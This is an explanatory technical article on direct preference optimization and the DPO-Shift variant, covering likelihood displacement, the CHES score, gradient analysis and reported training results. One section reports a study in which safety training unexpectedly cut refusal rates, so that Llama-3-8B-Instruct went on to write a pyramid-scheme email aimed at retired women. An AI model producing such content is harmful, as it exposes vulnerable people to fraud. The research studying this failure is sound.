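# DPO-Shift: a change to direct preference optimization that keeps chosen responses more likely

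## Why DPO can make chosen responses less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one rated better than the other. Training widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses, as intended, but often makes the better one less likely. DPO-Shift is a small change to DPO that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed to counter this side effect.

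### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms, called log-probabilities. A log-probability is at most zero, and one closer to zero means a more likely response.

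Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the log-probability of each one. Good example answers are expensive, though, and comparisons can be easier to collect, as Razin (2025) pointed out in the talk *Unintentional Unalignment*. So a second stage of training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. A human or a strong language model makes the choice. In UltraFeedback, a dataset common in this literature, different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses among their answers.

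The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues cut out the reward model with DPO in May 2023. At that time, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had only gone through SFT. DPO needs just one loss function:

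$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model after SFT. The constant $\beta$ is positive, often 0.1, and scales the two terms. The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset.

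The two terms inside the sigmoid are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. (The full derivation adds a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.) The reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and the reward accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin.

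The loss depends on the two responses only through that margin. At the start of training both rewards are zero, and the loss on a pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability then falls by 10 and the rejected one's falls by 15. The difference between the two log-probabilities has grown by 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 2 and the rejected one's had fallen by 3. But in the first case the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less likely. Reward accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the margin is positive in both.

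Several groups had noticed this before Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. By their definition, it occurs when the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the training data are both lower than they were before preference training. A remedy might therefore leave chosen responses more likely than DPO does but still less likely than they were at the start.

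Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse, such as a response with the opposite meaning.

### Displacement on a single prompt

Earlier papers offered several explanations. Tajwar and colleagues attributed the drop to limited model capacity and the presence of many training samples, Pal and colleagues pointed to responses that differ in only a few tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues suspected the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by reducing the problem to one prompt and responses of one token each.

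The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. One prompt Razin showed in the talk asks whether the model would say that doing bad things is sometimes necessary for important goals. The team ran one pass of SFT on three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B (the numbers are billions of parameters), using 1,000 prompts with labels such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". Then they ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly drawn prompt. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens and discarded runs where the loss ever rose, so that unstable training could not explain the result.

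| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable gains, similar meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "no" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" | none |
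| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

An 8-billion-parameter model has more than enough capacity for one prompt, and there are no other samples or tokens to interfere. Displacement also occurred without SFT. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.94 to 0.10, although the drops in OLMo-1B shrank to about 0.15. The earlier explanations may describe what makes displacement worse, but none of them is necessary for it to occur.

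As the last column shows, the probability goes to harmless variants when the two tokens mean opposite things, as "Yes" and "No" do, but some of it goes to the opposite answer when they mean nearly the same thing. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" in all eight stable runs, by an average of 0.40 within five steps.

Each of these numbers is the largest fall between any two training steps, which need not include the start of training. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" first rose by 0.53 in five steps and then collapsed, and by step 100 two other spellings of "yes" had gained 0.69 and 0.26. Going by the step-by-step figures in the paper's appendix, the chosen token in four of the six pairs was, on average, still more likely at step 100 than at the start. Those runs show a fall from a peak, which is weaker than displacement as the paper defines it.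 The catastrophic shifts could also be brief or rare. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" surged but had given way to a lower-case "no" by step 25. In Llama-3-8B, "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were each among the tokens that gained most in only one of five stable runs. The experiment therefore establishes that displacement can occur and go badly wrong in the simplest possible setting, but it provides less evidence about how long the damage lasts.

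### Similar responses and the CHES score

Why would a push towards "No" and away from "Never" help "Yes"? It helps to look at a single small training step on one pair. Write $g^+$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters (its score gradient: the direction in parameter space that raises the response fastest) and $g^-$ for the rejected response's. DPO moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. The chosen response's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

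$$\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle.$$

The squared length of $g^+$ always pushes the chosen response's probability up. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is large when changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely, so pushing the rejected response's probability down also pushes the chosen one's down. If the inner product exceeds the squared length, the chosen response becomes less likely overall.

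A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector, the unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses, DPO pushes down the chosen token's probability harder the more its unembedding $W_{y^+}$ aligns with the rejected token's, $W_{y^-}$. Each of the other tokens gains log-probability in proportion to how well its unembedding aligns with $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, up to a term that they all share.

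That difference produces the opposite answers. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar unembeddings, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, which for "No" and "Never" presumably includes the negation. In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along "No" has length 0.16, while the part perpendicular to it has length 3.14. Almost all of the push is therefore in a direction unrelated to "No", and a token like "yes" can happen to lie in that direction.

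For longer responses the hidden embeddings come in too. From the corresponding theorem the team derived a measure of how alike a model's internal representations of two responses are, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2$$

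Here $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding after the model has read the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' vectors minus the squared length of the chosen response's vector. It has the same form as the expression in the gradient step, with the sign reversed. A higher score should mean more displacement.

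To simplify the problem, the derivation treats hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust freely and assumes infinitely small steps. It describes the direction of change at one instant, not where a whole training run ends up. The theorem also attaches a coefficient to each inner product, and the score sets all of these coefficients to one because most are positive in practice (over 69% on average). The movement of the hidden embeddings has to be part of the explanation. Ren and Sutherland had suggested that displacement comes from a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the rejected response moves probability to tokens that are already likely. But Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token's probability never falls in the linear, one-token model behind that suggestion, where the hidden embedding stays fixed.

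Despite its shortcuts, the CHES score predicted well how training changes the likelihood of chosen responses. The team ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking (lowest, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and highest), and trained a separate model on each subset. Ordering the subsets by score exactly matched ordering them by how much likelihood the chosen responses lost. On the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the two texts and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, had almost no predictive power. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a second preference dataset.

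Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a long rejected response gets a high score partly because it contributes more positive terms. To filter data, the team therefore used a length-normalized version of the score, which divides the first term by $|y^+||y^-|$ and the second by $|y^+|^2$.

Pairs with similar responses are easy to find in real data. Yang and colleagues cite an UltraFeedback example in which the chosen and rejected responses are both the single word "Female."

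### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

Displacement is often harmless in ordinary use. Many successful chat models were trained with DPO, and Razin and colleagues say they do not expect catastrophic displacement everywhere. In their last experiment, they test for it in safety training, where it would do damage.

They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and tried to make them refuse more. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model, PairRM, broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so most of the data trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

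DPO made two models refuse less often, even though refusing was the only goal of the training. After one pass, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. In one case, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had twice declined to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

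The team then compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss to directly reward a higher log-probability for the chosen response. The second used "gold" training pairs, made up of responses from various models, in which humans had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores.

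| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −48.1 | −59.2 | falls sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +28.6 | +20.2 | does not fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +24.9 | +54.6 | higher than with the SFT term |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −27.7 | −45.7 | higher than with the SFT term |

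The ranking of the remedies is based on averages over three runs, which the first version of *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) plots for the training prompts. The comparison was fair to the SFT term because the team tried three strengths of it for each model and kept the one that gave the most refusals.

In the filtered runs, chosen responses lost a great deal of probability, yet the models still refused more often than those trained with the SFT term, which made chosen responses much more likely. Most of the low-scoring pairs have a refusal as the chosen response and a non-refusal as the rejected one, so pushing the model away from the rejected response pushes it away from complying. The probability that the chosen refusals lost presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. Either way, the log-probability of the chosen response is a poor guide to how the model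 behaves, and raising it does not by itself show that the answers improve.

The kind of pair used in training evidently matters, even if the amount of training does too. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals, a minority of the data, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs. The filtering results alone could reflect either factor, because filtering also cuts the amount of training. Five percent of the training set is roughly 18 pairs, and there was no run on a random 5% for comparison. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, and refusal rates fell again beyond that, which is consistent with both explanations.

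Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should curate preference data so that the two responses in each pair differ clearly. This is sound advice where data is plentiful or easy to regenerate, but the filtering level they used discards 95% of the pairs, and they leave open whether CHES filtering helps with general instruction following. Yang and colleagues instead keep every pair and change the loss. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor slightly below 1.

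## What the DPO-Shift loss changes and what its theorem proves

Yang and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose two responses are nearly identical, such as two answers that both mean "Dan got coke", so their loss penalizes the rejected response less than DPO does.

### The loss and its gradient

DPO-Shift adds one factor to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Shift}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-f(\lambda)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

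The weight $f(\lambda)$, or $f$ for short, normally lies between 0 and 1. When $f = 1$, the loss is the same as DPO's. If $f$ were 0, the rejected response would drop out, and the loss would only reward making the chosen response more likely, much as SFT does.

The weight can stay constant or change during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the rising schedule sets $f = \lambda_{\min} + \frac{t}{T}(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})$ and the falling schedule sets $f = \lambda_{\max} - \frac{t}{T}(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})$. Yang and colleagues fix $\lambda_{\max}$ at 1, so the rising schedule ends as DPO and the falling one starts as DPO.

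To see what $f$ does, write $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two implicit rewards. With $g^+$ and $g^-$ as the score gradients again, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on one pair moves the parameters by

$$\eta\, c\,(g^+ - f g^-), \qquad c = \beta\,\sigma(f r^- - r^+).$$

The factor $c$ multiplies both the push toward the chosen response and the push against the rejected one, and it shrinks as the model learns to separate the two. Only the push against the rejected response is also multiplied by $f$, so the chosen push has $1/f$ times as much weight, which is about 1.05 times at $f = 0.95$ and twice at $f = 0.5$.

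In the pair where both responses are "Female.", $g^+ = g^-$, so DPO's two pushes cancel and the pair has no effect on the model. Under DPO-Shift, a push of $(1-f)g^+$ remains and makes the response more likely. DPO makes the chosen response less likely when $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, which can happen only if the rejected response's gradient is longer than the chosen response's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the rejected response's gradient is often longer.

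Adding a constant inside the sigmoid would not have the same effect as DPO-Shift. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset $\Delta$ there, which gives $-\log\sigma(r^+ - r^- - \Delta)$. The offset grows with the difference in quality between the two responses, so the model has to separate a much better response by a wider margin. But the offset is constant for a given pair and has no gradient, so it changes only $c$, and the step still runs along $g^+ - g^-$, as in DPO. If a pair's chosen response loses probability under DPO, it also loses probability with the offset, and faster when the offset is positive. The same is true of R-DPO, whose offset depends on the lengths of the two responses. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists R-DPO with DPO among the methods that weight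 the two responses equally.

### One small step compared with DPO

Theorem 2.1, the main theoretical result on DPO-Shift, compares two models that start from the same parameters and take one small step each, one with DPO and one with DPO-Shift. If $c$ is the same for both, the two steps differ by $\eta c(1-f)g^-$. A small step changes any smooth quantity by the inner product of its gradient with the movement of the parameters. The chosen response's log-probability therefore ends up higher under DPO-Shift than under DPO by

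$$(1-f)\,u_1, \qquad u_1 = \eta c\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle.$$

The theorem's other quantity is reward accuracy. It jumps whenever a margin changes sign, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid of the margin. The gradient of this smoothed accuracy points along $g^+ - g^-$. Its inner product with the difference between the two steps is

$$(1-f)\,u_2, \qquad u_2 = \eta c k\left(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\right),$$

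where $k$ is a positive factor that comes from the sigmoid. The theorem states both results for averages over the dataset.

$u_1$ has the same sign as the inner product, so it is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. $u_2$ is negative when the inner product is smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$. By the formulas of Yuan and colleagues, that is also the condition for a DPO step to make the rejected response less likely. When $u_1$ is positive and $u_2$ is negative, the theorem describes a trade-off in which a weight below 1 makes the chosen response more likely than DPO would but gives lower smoothed accuracy.

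Yang and colleagues checked the signs for each pair on Llama 3-8B after SFT and found $u_1$ positive for 71.4% of pairs and $u_2$ negative for 81.7%. In the appendix, they instead call the 81.7% "positive", which must be a slip. If $u_2$ is positive, the inner product exceeds a squared length, so $u_1$ is positive too. The share of pairs with a positive $u_2$ therefore can't exceed 71.4%.

The same logic splits the pairs into three groups, provided that both figures come from the same pairs:

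| Share of pairs | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Effect of $f<1$, compared with a DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6% | negative | negative | chosen response less likely, margin smaller |
| 53.1% | positive | negative | chosen response more likely, margin smaller |
| 18.3% | positive | positive | chosen response more likely, margin larger |

Only about half of the pairs show the trade-off individually. The theorem is about averages, and a few pairs with very large gradients could outweigh many others, so these counts support the expected signs but don't prove them.

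Yuan and colleagues used simplified models to study why the inner product is positive for most pairs but not all. They proved that it is negative when each response is a single token, only the last layer can learn, and the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidate tokens. The inner product increases when the two responses share tokens after the point where they differ. Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the full responses were "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further with longer shared endings. This supports the reasoning behind DPO-Shift, at least for responses that share much of their wording.

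The theorem shows that both gaps to DPO are proportional to $1-f$, so going from $f = 0.95$ to $f = 0.9$ doubles both the gain in chosen log-probability and the loss in smoothed accuracy. It therefore gives no basis for preferring one value of $f$ over another. Actual reward accuracy may fall less than smoothed accuracy, because a slightly smaller margin still counts as positive, but the size of the difference has to be measured experimentally.

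### What the proof leaves out

The theorem compares DPO-Shift with DPO, not with the model before training. A positive $u_1$ means that the chosen response loses less probability, or gains more, than it would under DPO. Whether its probability rises at all depends on how $\|g^+\|^2$ compares with $f\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$. A pair can have a positive $u_1$ without any displacement under DPO, so the 71.4% is not the share of displaced pairs. The chosen response can also keep losing probability under DPO-Shift when $u_1$ is positive.

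The proof also uses the same $c$ for both losses. This is exact at the start of training, when both rewards are zero and $c = \beta/2$, but the two values differ later. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one by 30, then $r^+ = -1$ and $r^- = -3$. DPO's $c$ is then $0.119\beta$, and DPO-Shift's at $f = 0.95$ is $0.136\beta$, because the smaller weight on the rejected reward shrinks the margin. DPO-Shift's rejected push is $f$ times its $c$, or $0.129\beta$, which is stronger than DPO's. If the inner product is more than about 1.7 times $\|g^+\|^2$ at that point, a DPO-Shift step lowers the chosen response's probability more than a DPO step from the same model would. The theorem's ordering can therefore reverse during training, although the ratio of DPO-Shift's chosen push to its rejected push stays at $1/f$.

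The proof's third simplification is to ignore interactions between pairs. Each training step averages over a batch, and the update from one pair affects the responses in all the others. A batch of 64 pairs has 64 inner products between a chosen response and its own rejected response, and 4,032 between a chosen response and another pair's rejected response. The proof drops the average from its notation and keeps only the first kind, which is also the kind Yang and colleagues measured. Rejected responses to unrelated prompts probably have less in common with a given chosen response, but there are many more of them.

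There is a simpler limit that needs no gradients at all. Suppose the chosen log-probability falls by $a$ and the rejected one by $b$. The expression inside the sigmoid is then $\beta(fb - a)$, and the loss is lower than at the start whenever

$$b > \frac{a}{f}.$$

At $f = 0.95$, if the chosen response falls by 10, the loss drops below its starting value only if the rejected response falls by more than about 10.5, compared with 10 under DPO. Joint falls also lower the loss by less. With the falls of 10 and 15 from the earlier example, it drops to about 0.50 instead of 0.47. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that a model can keep lowering the DPO loss through the rejected response alone, whatever happens to the chosen one. The same holds for DPO-Shift at any positive $f$, so both responses can still fall together, because a large enough fall $b$ in the rejected response makes up for any fall $a$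 in the chosen one.

DPO-Shift also rewards some joint increases in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities that DPO would penalize for shrinking the margin. For example, if the chosen log-probability rises by 10 and the rejected one by 10.4, the margin shrinks by 0.4, but the DPO-Shift loss at $f = 0.95$ falls slightly.

### How small the weight has to be

For a given pair, how far below 1 does $f$ have to go before the chosen response stops falling? Yuan and colleagues had already derived the condition for any ratio of chosen to rejected weight. Chen and colleagues turned it into a range, which they call the disentanglement band. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two score gradients, and suppose it is positive, as they find it typically is. A small step then avoids lowering the chosen response and avoids raising the rejected one if the ratio $R$ of the chosen weight to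 the rejected weight satisfies

$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}.$$

If $R$ is below the band, both responses become less likely, and if it is above the band, both become more likely. DPO has $R = 1$ on every pair, which is often too low. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, both likelihoods often fell.

DPO-Shift is not among the methods they analysed, but its ratio is $1/f$, so their condition translates directly:

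$$\rho\,\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|} \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g^+\|}{\|g^-\|}.$$

Suppose the gradient of the chosen response has length 1, that of the rejected response has length 1.25, and the cosine between them is 0.9. Their inner product is $1 \times 1.25 \times 0.9 = 1.125$. The chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to $1 - 1.125f$, and the rejected one in proportion to $1.125 - 1.5625f$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the growth of the margin, up to the constant factor $\beta$.

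| $f$ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Growth of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.125 | −0.438 | 0.313 |
| 0.95 | −0.069 | −0.359 | 0.291 |
| 0.85 | +0.044 | −0.203 | 0.247 |
| 0.60 | +0.325 | +0.188 | 0.138 |

For this pair, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected response less likely when $f$ is between 0.72 and 0.89. At $f = 0.95$, the chosen response still becomes less likely, but its fall is 45% smaller than under DPO, and the margin grows 7% more slowly. At 0.85, the chosen response becomes slightly more likely, and the margin grows about a fifth more slowly than under DPO. At 0.60, the rejected response also becomes more likely.

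If $f$ were below about 0.29, the margin would shrink. Under DPO, a small step on a single pair never shrinks the margin, because its growth is proportional to $\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$. DPO-Shift loses this guarantee on the pairs it is meant to help, since a small enough $f$ makes the margin shrink whenever DPO lowers the chosen response's probability.

A weight of 0.95 stops the fall in the chosen response's likelihood only on pairs where DPO nearly stops it already, with $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ at most about 5% larger than $\|g^+\|^2$. A weight of 0.5 stops it until the inner product reaches twice $\|g^+\|^2$. How many real pairs fall within either limit depends on the gradients' lengths and the cosines between them, which the sign counts from Llama 3-8B don't include.

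The band also narrows as the responses become more alike. When $\rho$ is close to 1, its two edges nearly meet at $f = \|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$, and almost any fixed weight will be too high or too low. The range of weights that preserve the chosen response and suppress the rejected one is therefore narrowest for near-identical pairs, which are the pairs that motivated DPO-Shift.

Like Theorem 2.1, the band describes one small step on one pair. Chen and colleagues use it to find the direction of change, and say it is not meant to predict whole training runs. The band avoids the problem with $c$ because $c$ scales both changes equally and so can't alter their signs.

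### Weights above 1 and a weight for each pair

If $u_1$ is negative, $u_2$ is negative too, and a weight above 1 would improve both quantities. Yang and colleagues point this out but expect the average $u_1$ to be negative very rarely, because responses in existing datasets tend to be similar. They discourage weights above 1, and when they tried 1.05, the model soon broke down.

However, $u_1$ is negative for more than a quarter of individual pairs, by the paper's count. The paper therefore suggests, as future work, measuring every pair's $u_1$ before training and giving each pair its own weight, below 1 where $u_1$ is positive and above 1 where it is negative. This would require computing gradients for the whole training set, and the measurements would go out of date as the model changed.

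The sign of $u_1$ is also a coarse guide to choosing the weight. When it is negative, a DPO step on that pair already makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so a larger weight would only speed this up. When it is positive but the inner product is smaller than $\|g^+\|^2$, DPO still makes the chosen response more likely, so a lower weight may reduce the margin without preventing any fall. The gradient lengths can also be used to set the weight, since the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $f = \|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$, or 0.8 in the worked example. Reward calibration, the method Chen and colleagues built on the band, targets the corresponding ratio during training.

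*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a per-pair weight differently. Its loss has the same form as DPO-Shift's, but the weight is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses, scaled so that the difference lies between 0 and 1. In one example, both responses correctly work out how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. They score 0.95 and 0.91, so the weight is 0.04 and the loss hardly pushes down the rejected solution. Computing this weight requires no gradients, but two responses of similar quality can still have different gradients, because they can be worded quite differently.

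Lan and colleagues compared the trained models with the model before preference training, a comparison Theorem 2.1 does not make. On held-out pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.1, the chosen responses' average log-probability per token rose by 0.030, whereas under DPO it fell by 0.183. Chosen responses can therefore become more likely than they were before training, at least on average and for near-ties, where these weights are far below the 0.95 or so that counts as mild in DPO-Shift. The rejected responses in the same group fell by 0.076 per token. According to the band, they should have risen with a weight of 0.1 or less, unless their gradients had very little in common with those of the chosen responses. Other pairs in the training data may instead have pushed them down, which neither the band nor the theorem accounts for.

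## What the authors' own training runs found

Theorem 2.1 describes one training step, but one pass over UltraFeedback takes nearly 500 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore trained full models with many values of the weight $f$ and compared them with DPO, first on likelihood and reward accuracy and then on the quality of the models' answers.

The team started from two base models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B. Both had one pass of SFT on UltraChat-200k, a collection of chat conversations, though for Llama the team used a model that other researchers had already trained this way. The team then did one pass of preference training on either UltraFeedback or Capybara-preferences. Capybara has no test set, so they held out a random 5% of it.

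For each combination of model and dataset, the DPO-Shift team trained with DPO, with ten constant weights from 0.5 to 0.95, and with six schedules that changed the weight during training. Three schedules raised the weight to 1 from 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, and three lowered it from 1 to one of those values. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the team also tested constant weights of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.05. The total of more than 70 settings is a thorough sweep of one parameter, but the team reports no repeats with different random seeds, so readers have to judge the random variation from the results themselves.

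### Chosen likelihood and reward accuracy

On the test pairs, smaller weights made both the chosen and the rejected responses more likely. At the lowest weights, reward accuracy also fell clearly:

| Constant $f$ | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, Capybara | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, Capybara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.4% | 64.7% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| 0.6 | 71.8% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| 0.7 | 72.7% | 73.3% | 71.0% | 63.3% |
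| 0.8 | 73.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| 0.9 | 73.0% | 73.3% | 71.1% | 68.0% |
| 0.95 | 74.3% | 72.9% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| 1 (DPO) | 73.9% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 67.4% |

The trade-off is much less regular for weights closer to 1. For Llama on Capybara, every constant weight from 0.7 to 0.95 gave higher accuracy than DPO. For Qwen on UltraFeedback, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.95 lowered accuracy by two points, and reducing it further to 0.7 did not lower accuracy any more. Theorem 2.1 is therefore a poor guide to how much a given weight will reduce accuracy over a whole run.

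Some of the irregularity is probably noise. Yang and colleagues plot a few settings twice, with different results. On UltraFeedback, Llama's accuracy at a constant 0.75 is 73.1% in one plot and 72.2% in another, and under DPO it is 73.9% and 73.4%. On Capybara, Llama's accuracy is 63.2% at 0.65 but above 70% at both 0.6 and 0.7. A difference of a point or less between two settings means little.

Yang and colleagues report that at $f = 0.99$, Llama's chosen responses shifted obviously towards higher likelihood, while accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 73.4% for DPO. Weakening the push against the rejected response by 1% makes very little difference in one step. The effect may build up over a whole run, but without repeated DPO runs it is hard to know how much two runs would differ by chance.

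They also found that lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.75 during training balances likelihood and accuracy better than holding it at 0.75. On Llama, accuracy was 73.4% with the falling weight and 72.2% with the constant one. But the falling weight averages 0.875, so a higher constant would be a fairer comparison. The learning rate probably raises the effective average further. The team's released Qwen baseline used a cosine schedule, which shrinks the learning rate towards zero. If the Llama runs did the same, most of the learning happened while $f$ was still high, and the average weighted by learning rate is about 0.92. Constant weights of 0.9 and 0.95 reached 73.0% and 74.3%, so lowering $f$ during training may be no better than using a constant closer to 1.

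The largest gain from schedules is doubtful. For Qwen on Capybara, all six schedules scored between 73.5% and 75.1%, while DPO and a constant weight of 0.95 both scored about 67%. Two of the schedules keep the weight between 0.95 and 1, so they should also score about 67%. A different test split or some other change in set-up seems more likely than a real effect, and Yang and colleagues offer no explanation.

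Llama's responses became unreadable in the run with $f = 1.05$. The loss function may explain why. When $f$ is above 1, the loss falls if both responses' log-probabilities drop by the same amount. At $f = 1.05$, a drop of 100 in both raises the expression inside the sigmoid by $5\beta$. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss this way. When $f$ is below 1, the loss falls if both rise equally, but log-probabilities can't go above zero.

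### Likelihood before and after training

Did any of these weights leave chosen responses as likely as they were before preference training? Yang and colleagues plot the SFT model's likelihoods next to the others but print no averages. They have released their code and trained checkpoints, though, and one checkpoint page shows how far the likelihood fell under DPO. Hugging Face's *DPO Shift Qwen 2 7B Ultrafeedback fixed 1.0*, the page for a Qwen baseline with $f = 1$, logs test results every 50 steps. The logged rewards and log-probabilities imply that $\beta$ was 0.01, which makes it possible to work out the values at step 0:

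| Step | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −333.3 | −306.7 | not defined |
| 100 | −327.8 | −308.3 | 73.0% |
| 200 | −357.7 | −357.3 | 71.4% |
| 300 | −379.1 | −394.3 | 74.2% |
| 450 | −393.8 | −416.8 | 73.8% |

The chosen responses became slightly more likely at first, then much less likely, and ended about 60 below where they started. In this set-up, DPO-Shift would have to offset that whole drop to keep them as likely as before.

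After 100 steps, DPO's accuracy was already within a percentage point of its final value, and the chosen responses were still more likely than before training. The average margin was only 0.07, against 0.50 at the end, so the early model may well give worse answers. Still, stopping DPO early or lowering its learning rate might also limit the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses, so either would have been an informative baseline for DPO-Shift. The accuracies in the log are all multiples of 1/252, so they probably come from about 250 pairs and could easily be off by three percentage points. The run may also differ from the one in the paper, because its learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$ and the paper gives $6\times10^{-7}$.

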